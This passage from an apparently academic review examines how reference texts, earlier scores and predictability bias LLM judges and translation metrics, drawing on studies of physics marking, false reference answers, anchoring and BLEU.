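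A judge with no reference would therefore report lower coherence after heavier intervention if the writing got worse. Steering damages text much more crudely than simplification does, so the size of these drops is little help in estimating how far Re-RIGHT's scores should fall. The drops also don't show that the original had no effect on those scores.

### A preference for predictable text

A judge may also favour text it can easily predict. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity, calculated from the probability a language model gives each successive token. A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

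Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, compared GPT-4's ratings of news summaries with those of human experts. The dataset had 16 summaries of each of 100 articles. They grouped the summaries by coherence rating and used a GPT-3 model to measure the average perplexity of each group, then did the same for the articles:

| Coherence rating | Summaries, rated by GPT-4 | Summaries, rated by experts | Articles, rated by GPT-4 | Articles, rated by experts |
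|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 8.32 | 7.67 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 8.09 | 7.73 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 7.72 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 6.51 | 7.63 |

Average summary perplexity fell by 2.81 between ratings of 2 and 5 for GPT-4 and by 0.44 for the experts, so GPT-4's ratings tracked predictability far more closely. The results for article perplexity are even more relevant here, because GPT-4 had the article in its prompt. It gave higher coherence ratings to summaries of predictable articles, while the experts' ratings had no such relationship. This suggests that a second text in the prompt can influence a score meant to describe only the summary, but it does not show that GPT-4 penalized summaries for being unlike the articles.

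Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a similar preference when models chose between two chatbot answers. Four of the six judges in their main perplexity analysis favoured predictable answers more strongly than human raters did. For most of the judges, this preference was about the same whether or not they had written one of the answers. The researchers concluded that models may favour their own writing because it is familiar.

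Later work supports this only in part. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), text from a judge's own model family had a perplexity of about 2 for that judge, compared with about 4 for text from other families. Adjusting for predictability cut the estimated family preference by 61%, but good writing might be both easier to predict and more deserving of a high score. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs with similar perplexity and still found self-preference among the most predictable ones. The effect was clear on coding problems and very small on health questions. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tested a judge on pairs of answers in different languages. The judge's preferences correlated with differences in perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4.

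Some preference for predictable text is justified, since grammatical errors are hard to predict. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) used perplexity itself as a quality score and compared it with scores from prompted judges. For fluency, perplexity had a correlation of 0.43 with human ratings, compared with 0.31 for the judges. For naturalness, the correlations were 0.27 for perplexity and about 0.46 for the judges. Re-RIGHT's prompt covers both qualities, so not every point that goes with predictability should be treated as bias. However, *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that the quality of generated text declines when it is either very predictable or very improbable.

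It is unclear how this would affect Re-RIGHT's scores. Easy words are common, which should make them more predictable, but "a small metal thing on its chest" is an unusual way to describe a harness. The original could also matter, because it comes before the rewrite in the prompt. Language models predict a phrase more easily once it has appeared, so reusing the original's wording should make a rewrite more predictable to the judge. A judge that gives predictable text higher scores would then reward similarity without being told to. This could plausibly create a penalty for difference, but none of these studies tested this.

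However, unpredictable text doesn't always get a low coherence score. Herbster and colleagues tested two methods that steer only the tokens whose activations look misaligned. On Qwen3.6-27B, the steered answers had much higher cross-entropy than the model's normal honest or compassionate answers, but scored 92 to 95 for coherence, compared with 95 for the normal answers. The cross-entropy was computed with Qwen and the scores came from another model, so the answers may have been more predictable to the judge than to Qwen.

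### When one criterion affects another

A judge asked about fluency may also consider accuracy or completeness. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) designed 18 kinds of edit, each aimed at a particular aspect of quality, and found that language models confused these criteria. Xiao and colleagues (2023), as described in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026), found that a model's score for one quality of a summary sometimes matched human ratings of a different quality better than human ratings of the quality it was supposed to measure.

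Asking for several scores at once can make this worse. When Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 give four scores in one reply, its scores for coherence and for factual consistency with the article had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human scores. Re-RIGHT avoids this particular problem because its judge gives only one number.

People have the same weakness, known as the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises the marks for every separate trait. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in twelve models that scored student essays. On two sets of essays where it could compare models and people on the same scoring scheme, no model had a stronger halo effect than the more susceptible of the two human raters. Using human judges instead would not necessarily solve the problem, especially if they also saw the original.

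In Re-RIGHT, the judge may have deducted coherence points when a rewrite lost some of the original's meaning, but results from the version trained without the semantic preservation reward suggest that this effect was small. The judge could still be treating sophistication, or closeness to the original's style, as naturalness, and the meaning scores would not detect either error.

### How large the penalty could be

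The published English coherence score is 12.2 points lower at A1 than at C2. This gap is a rough upper limit on how much larger the penalty for difference is at A1, assuming that the A1 rewrites read no better than the C2 rewrites and that no other bias favours them. The scores give no lower limit, because awkward writing and a bias against simple prose could account for the whole gap.

Jeong and colleagues did not collect the measurements that would narrow this range. If native speakers had rated the A1 rewrites 8 points below the C2 ones on the same scale, about 4 points would be left to attribute to some kind of bias in the judges. Scoring the same rewrites without the originals would show how much of that bias depended on having the original in the prompt. Measuring similarity directly would show whether the deduction grew as the wording diverged. The training program already calculates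 the overlap in difficult words for its copying penalty, but the paper does not report the values.

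## Experiments that change the reference and keep the answer fixed

Re-RIGHT's scores cannot separate the effect of worse writing from a penalty for differing from the reference, because heavier rewriting can cause both. An experimenter can rule out worse writing by having a judge score the same answer twice, with a different reference each time. Since the answer stays the same, any change in its score beyond random variation comes from the reference.

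Quality then drops out of the equation for a judge's score:

change in score = (w × change in similarity) + noise

Suppose a judge gives a rewrite 80 when shown a source with a similarity of 0.7 to it, and 72 when an experimenter substitutes a source with a similarity of 0.3. The score fell by 8 points when similarity fell by 0.4, so w is about 20, regardless of how good the rewrite is.

This calculation assumes that a reference affects the score only through similarity, but a reference can also inform the judge. A correct solution to a physics problem may reveal an arithmetic error that the judge would otherwise have missed, in which case the score should fall. An incorrect solution may mislead the judge about the physics. The design therefore measures the reference's total effect on the score, which includes more than the penalty for difference.

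### Physics answers marked against false solutions

Yeadon and colleagues used this design with 1,151 physics questions from British school exams and university textbooks. GPT-3.5 wrote one answer to each question. Three people marked the answers against the official solutions, and the majority mark became the standard. All three agreed on 77% of the questions.

Five models then marked the same answers under three conditions. In the blind condition they saw only the question and the answer. In the second they also saw the correct solution, and in the third they saw a deliberately false solution instead. DeepSeek-V3.2 made the false solutions by altering the correct ones in one of five mechanical ways, such as doubling the main number, flipping a sign or making the result ten times too large.

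The prompt for marking with a solution included an instruction to be strict about what earned credit, in addition to the exception described earlier for clearly correct alternative methods. The prompt was the same for correct and false solutions, so the comparison between them is well controlled. The blind prompt did not include the strictness instruction, so comparisons with blind marking are slightly less well controlled.

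The errors below are average distances from the human mark, as a share of the marks available, so an error of 0.5 on a two-mark question is one mark. The committee's mark is the average of the five models' marks.

| Judge | Error, blind | Error, correct solution | Error, false solution | Rank correlation, correct solution | Rank correlation, false solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 | 0.863 | 0.640 |
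| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 | 0.885 | 0.719 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 | 0.873 | 0.744 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 | 0.817 | 0.589 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 | 0.828 | 0.619 |
| Committee | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 | 0.885 | 0.772 |

Compared with having no solution, a correct solution made every model more accurate and a false one made every model much less accurate. Random variation can't explain changes this large. When the researchers ran DeepSeek-V3.2 five times under each condition, 89 to 93% of the answers received the same mark every time.

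The clearest evidence comes from the 652 answers that the human markers gave full marks, where a judge can err only by marking too low. The models took off about 4% to 12% of the marks when they were given no solution or a correct one, and about 29% to 60% when they were given a false one. On five questions worth several marks each, all five models gave zero to an answer that the human markers had judged perfect.

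The models may have been following the prompt. Its exception covers a correct *method* that the solution does not use, but not an answer whose final result contradicts the solution's, so a judge that took the solution as authoritative could follow the instructions and still give zero. However, the prompt did not require the models to assume the solution was right, and an examiner who checked the physics would have noticed that it was wrong. The models did not always check the physics in the blind condition either, where they had no solution. All five gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers gave zero, mostly plausible-looking numbers that were wrong.

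This is strong evidence that judges defer to a reference, but not that they penalize unfamiliar wording. Doubling one number in a worked solution barely changes its wording or its similarity to the answer, yet the mark can drop to zero because the solution and the answer now give different results.

There is slight evidence that the models penalized wording when they were given correct solutions. Adding the solution cut the number of wrong answers that all five models gave full marks from 13 to 2, but the number of correct answers that all five gave zero rose from 9 to 12. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that a solution may give the models a stricter template, leading them to reject valid answers that are phrased differently. Three extra cases out of 1,151 are few, and the request for strictness could explain them.

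Models could be this rigid even without a solution. One question was how much longer a 100-metre soccer field is than a 100-yard American football field. All five models rejected the answer 9.361 yards, which the textbook rounds to 9.4.

### What happened to the rank order

False solutions made the marks much less accurate but left much of the ranking in place. The committee's rank correlation with the human marks was 0.849 in the blind condition, 0.885 with correct solutions and 0.772 with false ones. This is possible because a wrong answer usually matches neither the correct solution nor the false one and scores low with both, while many correct answers kept their marks despite the false solution.

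That result offers only limited reassurance about training. Each question had only one answer, so the correlation measures whether the models could tell a good answer to one question from a bad answer to another. In GRPO, the judge scores several candidates for the same prompt against the same reference. If the reference is misleading, the candidates closest to it may gain an advantage over better ones. The Durham experiment could not test for this without groups of answers to the same question.

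Yeadon and colleagues' main experiment asked for marks without any reasoning, as Re-RIGHT does, but they also tested whether reasoning helps. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to work step by step before giving a mark reduced its error under false solutions from 0.369 to 0.253. But DeepSeek-Reasoner, which generates its own reasoning before answering, had an error of 0.391 without that instruction. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that it may have used the extra reasoning to compare the answer with the solution rather than to check the physics.

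### Judges that disregard the reference

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) also gave judges false references in *Judging Against the Reference*, but they seem to have found the opposite. They concluded that the judges relied too much on their own knowledge and too little on the reference.

The researchers used short factual questions from four public datasets. For the question of who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup, the original reference is Gianluigi Buffon. In a "random swap", they replaced it with an answer of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset, such as Joyce John II, who was not a footballer. In a "plausible swap", GPT-5 supplied a believable wrong answer, such as the German goalkeeper Jens Lehmann. They kept only false references that conflicted with the answer the judges themselves gave or accepted.

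Each question had one candidate that gave the original answer in full sentences and another that gave the swapped answer. Thirteen judges graded both candidates against both references. They were prompted to grade against a "gold target", so the right verdict depended only on whether the candidate matched the reference, even when the reference was absurd. If the reference was Joyce John II, for example, a judge should have accepted that answer and rejected Buffon.

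Many judges failed at this. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on science questions fell from 96.0% to 36.2% with random swaps. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 37 points with random swaps and 13 points with plausible ones. GPT-5's accuracy fell by less than three points with either kind of swap.

These averages combine two tests. In one, the candidate is true and the reference is false, as with the correct physics answers at Durham. In the other, the candidate and the reference give the same false answer. The table shows the results of each test separately for six of the judges, using random swaps. The first number in each cell is how often the judge marked the true answer as wrong, and the second is how often it marked the matching false answer as right. A judge that always followed the reference would have 100% for both.

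| Judge | Search queries | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.7 / 26.8 | 85.5 / 14.0 |
| GPT-5 | 92.6 / 98.7 | 91.8 / 98.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.5 / 45.3 | 87.5 / 25.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.1 / 54.3 | 42.1 / 30.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 64.6 / 74.9 | 23.1 / 47.1 |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 70.7 / 96.2 | 24.0 / 92.7 |

GPT-4o nearly always rejected a true answer that contradicted the false reference. Its mistake was to also reject false answers that matched the reference. On the search queries, it marked an answer right 94.5% of the time when the answer was both true and in agreement with the reference, but rarely when only one of those held. In effect, GPT-4o required an answer to agree with both the reference and what it had learned in training.

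### How both findings can be true

The Durham judges saw many correct answers that contradicted a false solution but few false answers that agreed with one, because GPT-3.5 wrote its answers without seeing the false solutions and would have matched one only by accident. A judge that behaved like GPT-4o would therefore look deferential at Durham, where it would mark down the correct answers, but stubborn in Lee and colleagues' tests, where it would also mark down false answers that agreed with the reference. On the search queries, all thirteen of Lee and colleagues' judges marked most true answers wrong when the reference was false, from 65% for Qwen-2.5-72B to 99% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

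Four of the thirteen judges were exceptions on the science questions, marking the true answer wrong less than half the time. Qwen-2.5-72B did so only 23% of the time, even though it had been told to use the false reference. Some judges therefore override a false reference, and the choice of pairs tested does not fully explain the difference between the studies.

The strength of a model's prior knowledge of the answer probably explains some of the rest. Lee and colleagues found that judges followed false references more readily on fast-changing facts than on settled ones, and more readily when the false reference was a little-known person than when it was a celebrity. When they replaced the original reference with the judge's own mistaken answer, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared. A model may have seen the name of the 2006 goalkeeper many times in training, but it has to calculate the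 force on the bottom of a particular swimming pool. If it gives a mark without calculating, it has little to compare with the solution's number. The false physics solutions also resembled plausible swaps more than random ones, since an answer that is twice the correct value still looks like a physics answer.

The tests of reasoning fit this explanation fairly well. Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain its verdict before giving it. With random swaps on science questions, this increased the accuracy lost to false references from 49 points to 66. They then read 50 explanations from random-swap cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and all 50 relied on the model's own knowledge over the reference. At Durham, a similar instruction made DeepSeek-V3.2 more accurate, because there the judge was supposed to reject the false solution. In both experiments, writing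 out the reasoning weakened the reference's influence. But with plausible swaps it had the opposite effect on GPT-4o, reducing the loss on science questions from 22 points to 18, so step-by-step reasoning does not reliably make a judge independent of the reference.

Stronger instructions helped only partly. When Lee and colleagues warned the judge that the gold target might differ from its own knowledge and told it to use the target anyway, GPT-4o's loss of accuracy on the search queries shrank from 37 points to 23. If a direct order to rely on the reference works only partly, an order to ignore it may too. Re-RIGHT asks the judge to rate naturalness as if a native speaker had written the text, which is milder than an order to ignore the reference.

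An accurate but incomplete reference can also mislead a judge. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports scores for 26 correct answers that a list of accepted answers did not cover. Judges that had only the list gave them average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges that had retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

One result from Lee and colleagues is evidence against the idea that judges generally penalize answers worded differently from the reference. Their references were often a word or a number, while the candidates were full sentences. For example, the reference for the number of University of California campuses was "10", and the candidate was a sentence about campuses throughout the United States. The two have almost no overlap by the Jaccard index. When both the reference and the answer were true, the thirteen judges still marked the answer right between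 94.5% and 99.7% of the time on the search queries. The prompt instructed them that only meaning mattered, and they were able to follow that instruction on simple facts.

### Examples that come with a mark

The solutions and references so far had no score attached. Other experiments show the judge a text together with the score it received, which makes it harder to tell whether the text or the score caused any change.

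Yeadon and colleagues did this with the 55 essay scripts mentioned earlier. Each contained five short essays on topics such as the debate between the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Karl Popper. Five people marked every script, and the models marked them under three conditions. The table gives marks out of 100, with spread measured by standard deviation.

| Marking condition | Average mark | Spread | Committee's rank correlation with human marks |
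|---|---|---|---|
| Models, blind | 52.4 | 11.0 | 0.088 |
| Models, with marking guidance | 53.6 | 9.8 | −0.044 |
| Models, with guidance and scored examples | 64.0 | 4.3 | 0.034 |
| Human markers | 66.3 | 6.1 | – |

The guidance alone, which listed course content and ideas that an essay might include, barely changed the average. Adding five example scripts, each with its average human mark, raised the average by more than ten points and cut the spread by more than half.

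The marks on the example essays could explain this result almost entirely. The researchers chose scripts from near the bottom of the human range to near the top, but the human averages were so close together that the examples ran only from 12.2 to 14.2 out of 20, or 61 to 71 out of 100, with a mean of about 66. A marker who learned from the examples only that marks belong in the sixties would match the human average and produce a narrow spread, without being any better at recognizing a good essay.

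The rank correlation was already near zero in the blind condition, so its near-zero value with the examples does not mean that they destroyed the models' ability to rank essays. The human markers, as noted earlier, also barely agreed among themselves. Nor were the models marking at random. When DeepSeek-V3.2 marked the scripts blind several times, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.82 with one another. We can't tell from these data whether those consistent rankings were good.

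Li and colleagues varied the reference's score more systematically. They used about 4,800 human-rated chatbot responses from two datasets. Five judges scored each response from 1 to 5, first without a reference and then alongside a reference answer labelled with a score from 1 to 5. The reference answers worth 5 were already in the datasets. For the lower scores, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o took turns writing an answer to fit each score and checking that it fitted.

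Adding a 5-point reference changed between 35% and 49% of the scores, depending on the judge and the dataset. For GPT-4o, it changed about 46% on both datasets, compared with 16% to 25% for harmless alterations such as reversing the order of the scoring rubric or replacing the numerals with letters. Many of the changes caused by the reference were probably useful, because agreement with human ratings was at or near its best with a 5-point reference.

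When the reference had a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B tended to give responses the same score as the reference, or one close to it. A judge shown a weak answer labelled 2 should still give a much better response a 4 or 5. If it pulls that score down towards 2, it is treating the reference as a target rather than an example.

The experiment does not show whether the reference's text or its label moved the scores. A reference labelled 2 was also written to be worse than one labelled 5, so the text and the label changed together. Li and colleagues did not run a version that kept one reference answer and changed only its label. If scores still followed the label in that version, the number would be responsible.

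### A score with no reference text

A number can influence a judge even when there is no second text. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) studied systems that send work back for revision and leave the earlier score in the prompt. Psychologists call this effect anchoring in people. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people who had just seen a wheel of fortune stop at 65 gave higher estimates of the percentage of United Nations members that are African than people who had seen it stop at 10.

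The researchers used 20 fixed texts, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. Eight judges scored them from 0 to 5 under three conditions: with no history, with a note that the text was a revision, and with that note plus an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below 4, the acceptance threshold, so it carried no information about the text. The researchers made 192,000 calls in all.

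Seven of the eight judges gave lower average scores with the full note than with no history. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71, GPT-4.1's by 0.41 and Llama-3.3-70B's by only 0.03. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear change. The average fall was 0.32 for summaries and 0.28 for creative writing, but only 0.05 for code reviews.

How low the earlier score was sometimes made little difference. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with the full note. It was almost certain to give a score beginning with 4 whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. But on a summary, its score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier one. The full note added the attempt count as well as the earlier score, so Kapetanovic and colleagues attribute the fall to the note as a whole. They say that isolating the effect of the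 earlier score would require a matching note with an irrelevant number in its place.

Telling the judge to disregard the note helped in one of two experiments. GPT-4.1's score for the summary fell by 0.43 without the warning, 0.46 with it and 0.63 when the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis. In the other experiment, GPT-4.1 sorted real marketing messages into three compliance categories. The researchers took messages that an earlier classifier had labelled correctly and put a randomly chosen wrong label in the note. Accuracy fell from 76% to 68% without the warning and did not change with it.

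The five experiments changed different parts of the prompt:

| Experiment | What changed | Text or number? |
|---|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues, physics questions | The solution | Text |
| Lee and colleagues | The reference answer | Text |
| Yeadon and colleagues, essays | Example essays and their marks | Both |
| Li and colleagues | The reference answer and its score | Both |
| Kapetanovic and colleagues | A revision note, attempt count and earlier score | Number and note, with no reference text |

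Only the first two can show the effect of a reference's content alone. Re-RIGHT's prompt gives no score for the original, so the influence of such a score does not explain its results. The revision note is more relevant, because Re-RIGHT's prompt describes the text as a rewrite. A researcher who removed the original from that prompt would need to keep this description, or the scores might change for a reason unrelated to similarity.

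### From correctness to style

The two experiments on content are about whether an answer is correct. A judge has good reason to rely on the reference there, because a student whose result differs from the official solution is usually wrong. Wording that differs from a source text is not similar evidence of bad style. "Taking photos from the air" is no less natural because the original said "aerial photography". A judge that follows the official solution on the value of a force therefore might not follow a Wikipedia article on how a sentence should sound.

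A reference may have little influence on fluency scores, because a judge can assess fluency from the candidate alone, and Lee and colleagues' results suggest that references have less influence when a model has firm knowledge of its own. But the influence could also be strong. Unlike the correctness of a fact, the difference between 78 and 88 for naturalness is a matter of taste, and a judge with no firm basis for choosing may rely on whatever else is in the prompt, including the reference.

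The experiments that do include style don't settle this. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested summaries and creative writing, but with no reference text. Li and colleagues' judges scored general chatbot responses against rubrics covering many qualities, and the paper doesn't report the effect on coherence separately. The Durham essay markers considered accuracy, relevance and argument together. None of these experiments kept a well-written text fixed, replaced the reference with one that said the same thing in other words, and had judges score only how well the text read. Translation comes closer, because a good translation has to read well and may share few words with any particular reference.

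## What machine translation learned about raters and metrics given a reference

Researchers have often had raters grade machine translations against a single human reference translation, because the raters then need to know only one language. Well before LLM judges existed, researchers asked whether good translations scored lower for differing from the reference.

### Human raters given different references

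In *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, Fomicheva and Specia (2016) had people rate the same 100 Chinese-to-English machine translations against different references. Twenty native English speakers worked in four groups of five, and each group saw a different professional translation beside the machine's. They rated how much of the reference's meaning the machine translation expressed, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). Five more raters, who knew Chinese, saw the source text instead of a reference.

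One machine translation read "But all this is beyond the control of you." Raters whose reference was "But all this is beyond your control" gave it an average of 3.4, while those whose reference was "However, you cannot choose yourself" gave it 2.0. Over all 100 sentences, the groups' average scores ranged from 1.98 to 2.74. Raters who shared a reference also agreed slightly more than raters who did not (0.197 against 0.163 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance). Fomicheva and Specia concluded that the references strongly biased the raters, and recommended showing raters the source.

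*Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Ma, Graham and colleagues, 2017) found errors in the 2016 study's statistics. That study had estimated its margins of error by repeatedly drawing random samples of rater pairs, but it drew too few samples, made each one too small and calculated margins that were too narrow. With these errors corrected, the margins for the two kappa values overlapped, so the difference in agreement was no longer good evidence of bias.

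Ma and colleagues also discounted the gap between the group averages, because individual raters within one group differed by as much as 0.97 while the four group averages spanned only 0.76. But an average of five raters should vary much less than a single rater. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 between the highest and lowest averages, by a rough calculation from the spread within the groups. The choice of reference therefore probably did affect the scores.

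That still would not mean that raters rewarded similar wording. The reference that produced the highest average rating had the least word overlap with the machine translations. References can differ in other ways. For example, a vaguer reference contains less meaning that a translation could fail to convey.

Ma and colleagues then tested for a wording bias more directly. Crowd workers rated the same 100 translations twice on a 100-point scale, once against an ordinary reference and once against a corrected copy of the machine translation. Professional translators made the corrections from the source, without seeing any reference. A good translation with unusual wording needs few corrections, so it should score well against its corrected copy. If it scores badly against the ordinary reference, the raters are probably penalizing its wording.

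This hardly ever happened. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.885, and a second test on 70 translations from English into Spanish gave 0.854. Each test had one clear exception. In one, the reference contained a mistake. In the other, the machine's translation of "a straightforward man" meant "a simple man", while the reference translation meant "a sincere man". Neither exception was a matter of style.

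This is good evidence that people can recognize the same meaning in different words. It is weaker evidence about coherence scores, because the raters were not judging how well the translations read. The researchers also standardized the scores, which would hide a penalty that lowered every translation's score equally. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026), a benchmark of damaged references, misreports the study as extending the 2016 finding, although the study found no significant evidence of bias.

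### One human translation marked against another

Raters who see the source text must know both languages, but they can rate human translations alongside machine ones. Raters who instead compare each translation with a human reference can't rate that reference in the same way. This became a problem at WMT, an annual conference that compares translation systems. In 2019, its raters saw the source when they judged translations from English into German and Russian, but a reference for German into English. To compare people with machines in that direction, the organizers needed a second human translation, which the raters scored against the first. Its average score did not differ significantly from that of the best system, built by Facebook, and this led to a claim that the machine had matched human translators.

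Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, suspected that the second human translation was scored lower because it differed from the first, which was the reference. BLEU measures word overlap on a scale from 0 to 100. Against the reference, Facebook's translation scored 35.9 and the second human translation scored 21.9. Toral then showed two professional translators and one non-translator 317 source sentences with all three translations of each.

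Both professionals preferred the second human translation to the machine's, by 46% to 34% and by 57% to 35%, with the rest tied. They also preferred it to the first human translation. In their judgement, then, WMT had scored the better human translation by comparing it with the worse one. Toral concluded that reference bias seemed to have played a role in the claim of parity.

However, the non-translator also saw the source and still preferred the machine's version to the second human translation, by 66% to 19%. WMT's raters in 2019 were crowd workers and translation researchers, so a lack of professional training could explain their verdict even if the reference did not bias them. Toral's raters also saw more of the surrounding text. The reassessment is good evidence that the claim of parity was wrong, but it does not show how much of the error came from the reference.

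In the WMT campaigns from 2022 to 2024 that Kim and colleagues examined, annotators marked errors in the human reference the same way they did in the competing systems' output, so one human translation was not used as the standard for another.

### Counting shared words

For automatic metrics there is no doubt about a penalty for difference, because many of them measure nothing but similarity. BLEU, the most common, finds the share of a candidate's single words that also occur in the reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. It multiplies the four shares, takes the fourth root, and lowers the result if the candidate is shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is "the council rejected the plan on Monday":

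| Candidate | One word | Two words | Three words | Four words | BLEU (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the council rejected the plan on Sunday | 6/7 | 5/6 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 0.81 |
| on Monday councillors voted against the plan | 4/7 | 2/6 | 0/5 | 0/4 | 0 |

The first candidate scores 0.81 even though it gets the day wrong, while the second, a good paraphrase, scores zero. Researchers normally add up the matches over a whole test set, which avoids zeros but still favours systems that reuse the reference's phrasing.

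Human translators often keep the word order and sentence structure of the source, a style that researchers call translationese. A machine that does the same will match their phrasing more often than one that writes more naturally. In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) tried to remove this advantage by changing the references rather than the metric. They asked linguists to reword German reference translations as much as possible without changing the meaning.

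BLEU scores fell sharply when a paraphrased reference replaced the ordinary one, from 43.6 to 15.1 for the system that human raters liked best, but BLEU's ranking of systems moved closer to the human ranking. Across 22 systems, agreement between the two rankings rose from 0.72 to 0.79 on Kendall's tau, which compares rankings by counting how many pairs they put in the same order. In another comparison, human raters gave three systems 84.5, 86.1 and 87.8. With the ordinary reference, BLEU ranked the worst of them first. With the paraphrased reference, it ranked all three in the same order as the raters did, although its scores were very close (12.5, 12.7 and 12.9).

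Raters scored the paraphrases lower for accuracy than the originals (81.8 compared with 85.3). The paraphrases still worked better as references because translations got less credit for stock phrases such as "he said" in the source's word order. A larger share of the remaining matches were names and facts.

A follow-up study, *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2020), compared two systems built from the same components. The researchers chose one system's design by its BLEU scores on ordinary references and the other's by its BLEU scores on paraphrased references. The second system scored 5.2 BLEU points lower on ordinary references, which would normally be enough to reject it. But linguists rated its quality higher (4.72 against 4.27 on a six-point scale) and preferred its fluency in 64% of comparisons, against 27% for the first.

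Text simplification had a similar problem. *BLEU is Not Suitable for the Evaluation of Text Simplification* (Sulem, Abend and Rappoport, 2018) found that BLEU often correlated negatively with human ratings of simplicity, so it tended to score simpler sentences lower. For example, splitting a long sentence into short ones breaks up word sequences that may be intact in the reference.

Simplification researchers already had an alternative in SARI, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2016. It compares the output with both the source and a set of human simplifications. It gives separate credit for the words a system correctly adds, keeps and deletes, so a system that copies the source earns credit only for what it keeps. But SARI counts words and does not measure whether a new phrase sounds natural, which Re-RIGHT asks its judge to assess.

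### Language models as judges of translation

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Source Language*, tested whether LLM judges make more use of the source or the reference. The judges scored translations from 0, for no meaning preserved, to 100, for perfect meaning and grammar. They saw the translation alone, with the source, with a human reference, or with both. These are the results for GPT-3.5:

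| What the judge saw | System pairs in the right order | Kendall's tau, English–German | Kendall's tau, Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 75.9% | 0.181 | 0.228 |
| With source | 87.6% | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| With reference | 89.1% | 0.284 | 0.286 |
| With both | 87.6% | 0.255 | 0.274 |

The judge did better with the reference than with the source, and slightly worse with both than with the reference alone. The pattern was stronger for Llama-2-70B, which ranked 80.7% of system pairs correctly with the source, 88.7% with the reference and 84.3% with both. A Llama model that the researchers trained for the task also generally did best with the reference alone.

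The likely reason is that these models could compare two texts more easily in the same language than in different ones. They relied on the reference, but they did not necessarily penalize different wording, since a judge can use a reference to check the meaning. Huang and colleagues did not keep a translation fixed and change only the wording of its reference. Their result for references is also relevant to Re-RIGHT's source, which is in the same language as the rewrite. The judge can therefore compare the two as easily as GPT-3.5 could compare a translation with its reference.

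That study used GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which are now very old, and newer tests find a smaller benefit from references. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) found that giving Gemini-3-Flash a reference changed its correlation with human ratings by less than 0.07, and not consistently for the better. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports small improvements on every quality it measured. Kendall's tau with human scores rose from 0.41 to 0.46 for fidelity and from 0.45 to 0.47 for naturalness.

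The naturalness result is the closest of these to a coherence score. Adding the reference slightly improved the judge's ranking. It should have made the ranking worse if the judge had heavily penalized natural translations for differing from the reference and the human raters had not. A moderate penalty is still possible, because the reference may have helped the judge in other ways, and a similar deduction for every translation would not affect the ranking.

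### When the reference is worse than the candidate

A translation that is better than the reference has to differ from it somewhere. REBEAL shows that such translations have become common. In WMT's 2022 and 2023 campaigns, the human reference ranked first in five of the six language pairs examined. In 2024 it ranked first in none of the three examined. It came second of 15 for Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 for English to Spanish, while the two references for English to German came sixth and ninth of 19. Over the three years, annotators found errors in 19% to 87% of reference segments, depending on the language pair.

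To test how metrics respond to bad references, Kim and colleagues took 705 passages translated from English into German, Chinese and Korean and damaged the references in seven ways. They scored each machine translation against both the clean reference and the damaged one. The violation rate is the share of passages in which the translation scored higher against the damaged reference.

None of the metrics tested is a prompted LLM judge. chrF counts shared character sequences, and BERTScore compares numerical representations of words. UniTE, XCOMET and MetricX-24 are neural networks trained to predict translation quality. Three other metrics don't use the reference, so damaging it cannot affect their scores.

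| Damage to the reference | chrF | BERTScore | UniTE | XCOMET | MetricX-24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
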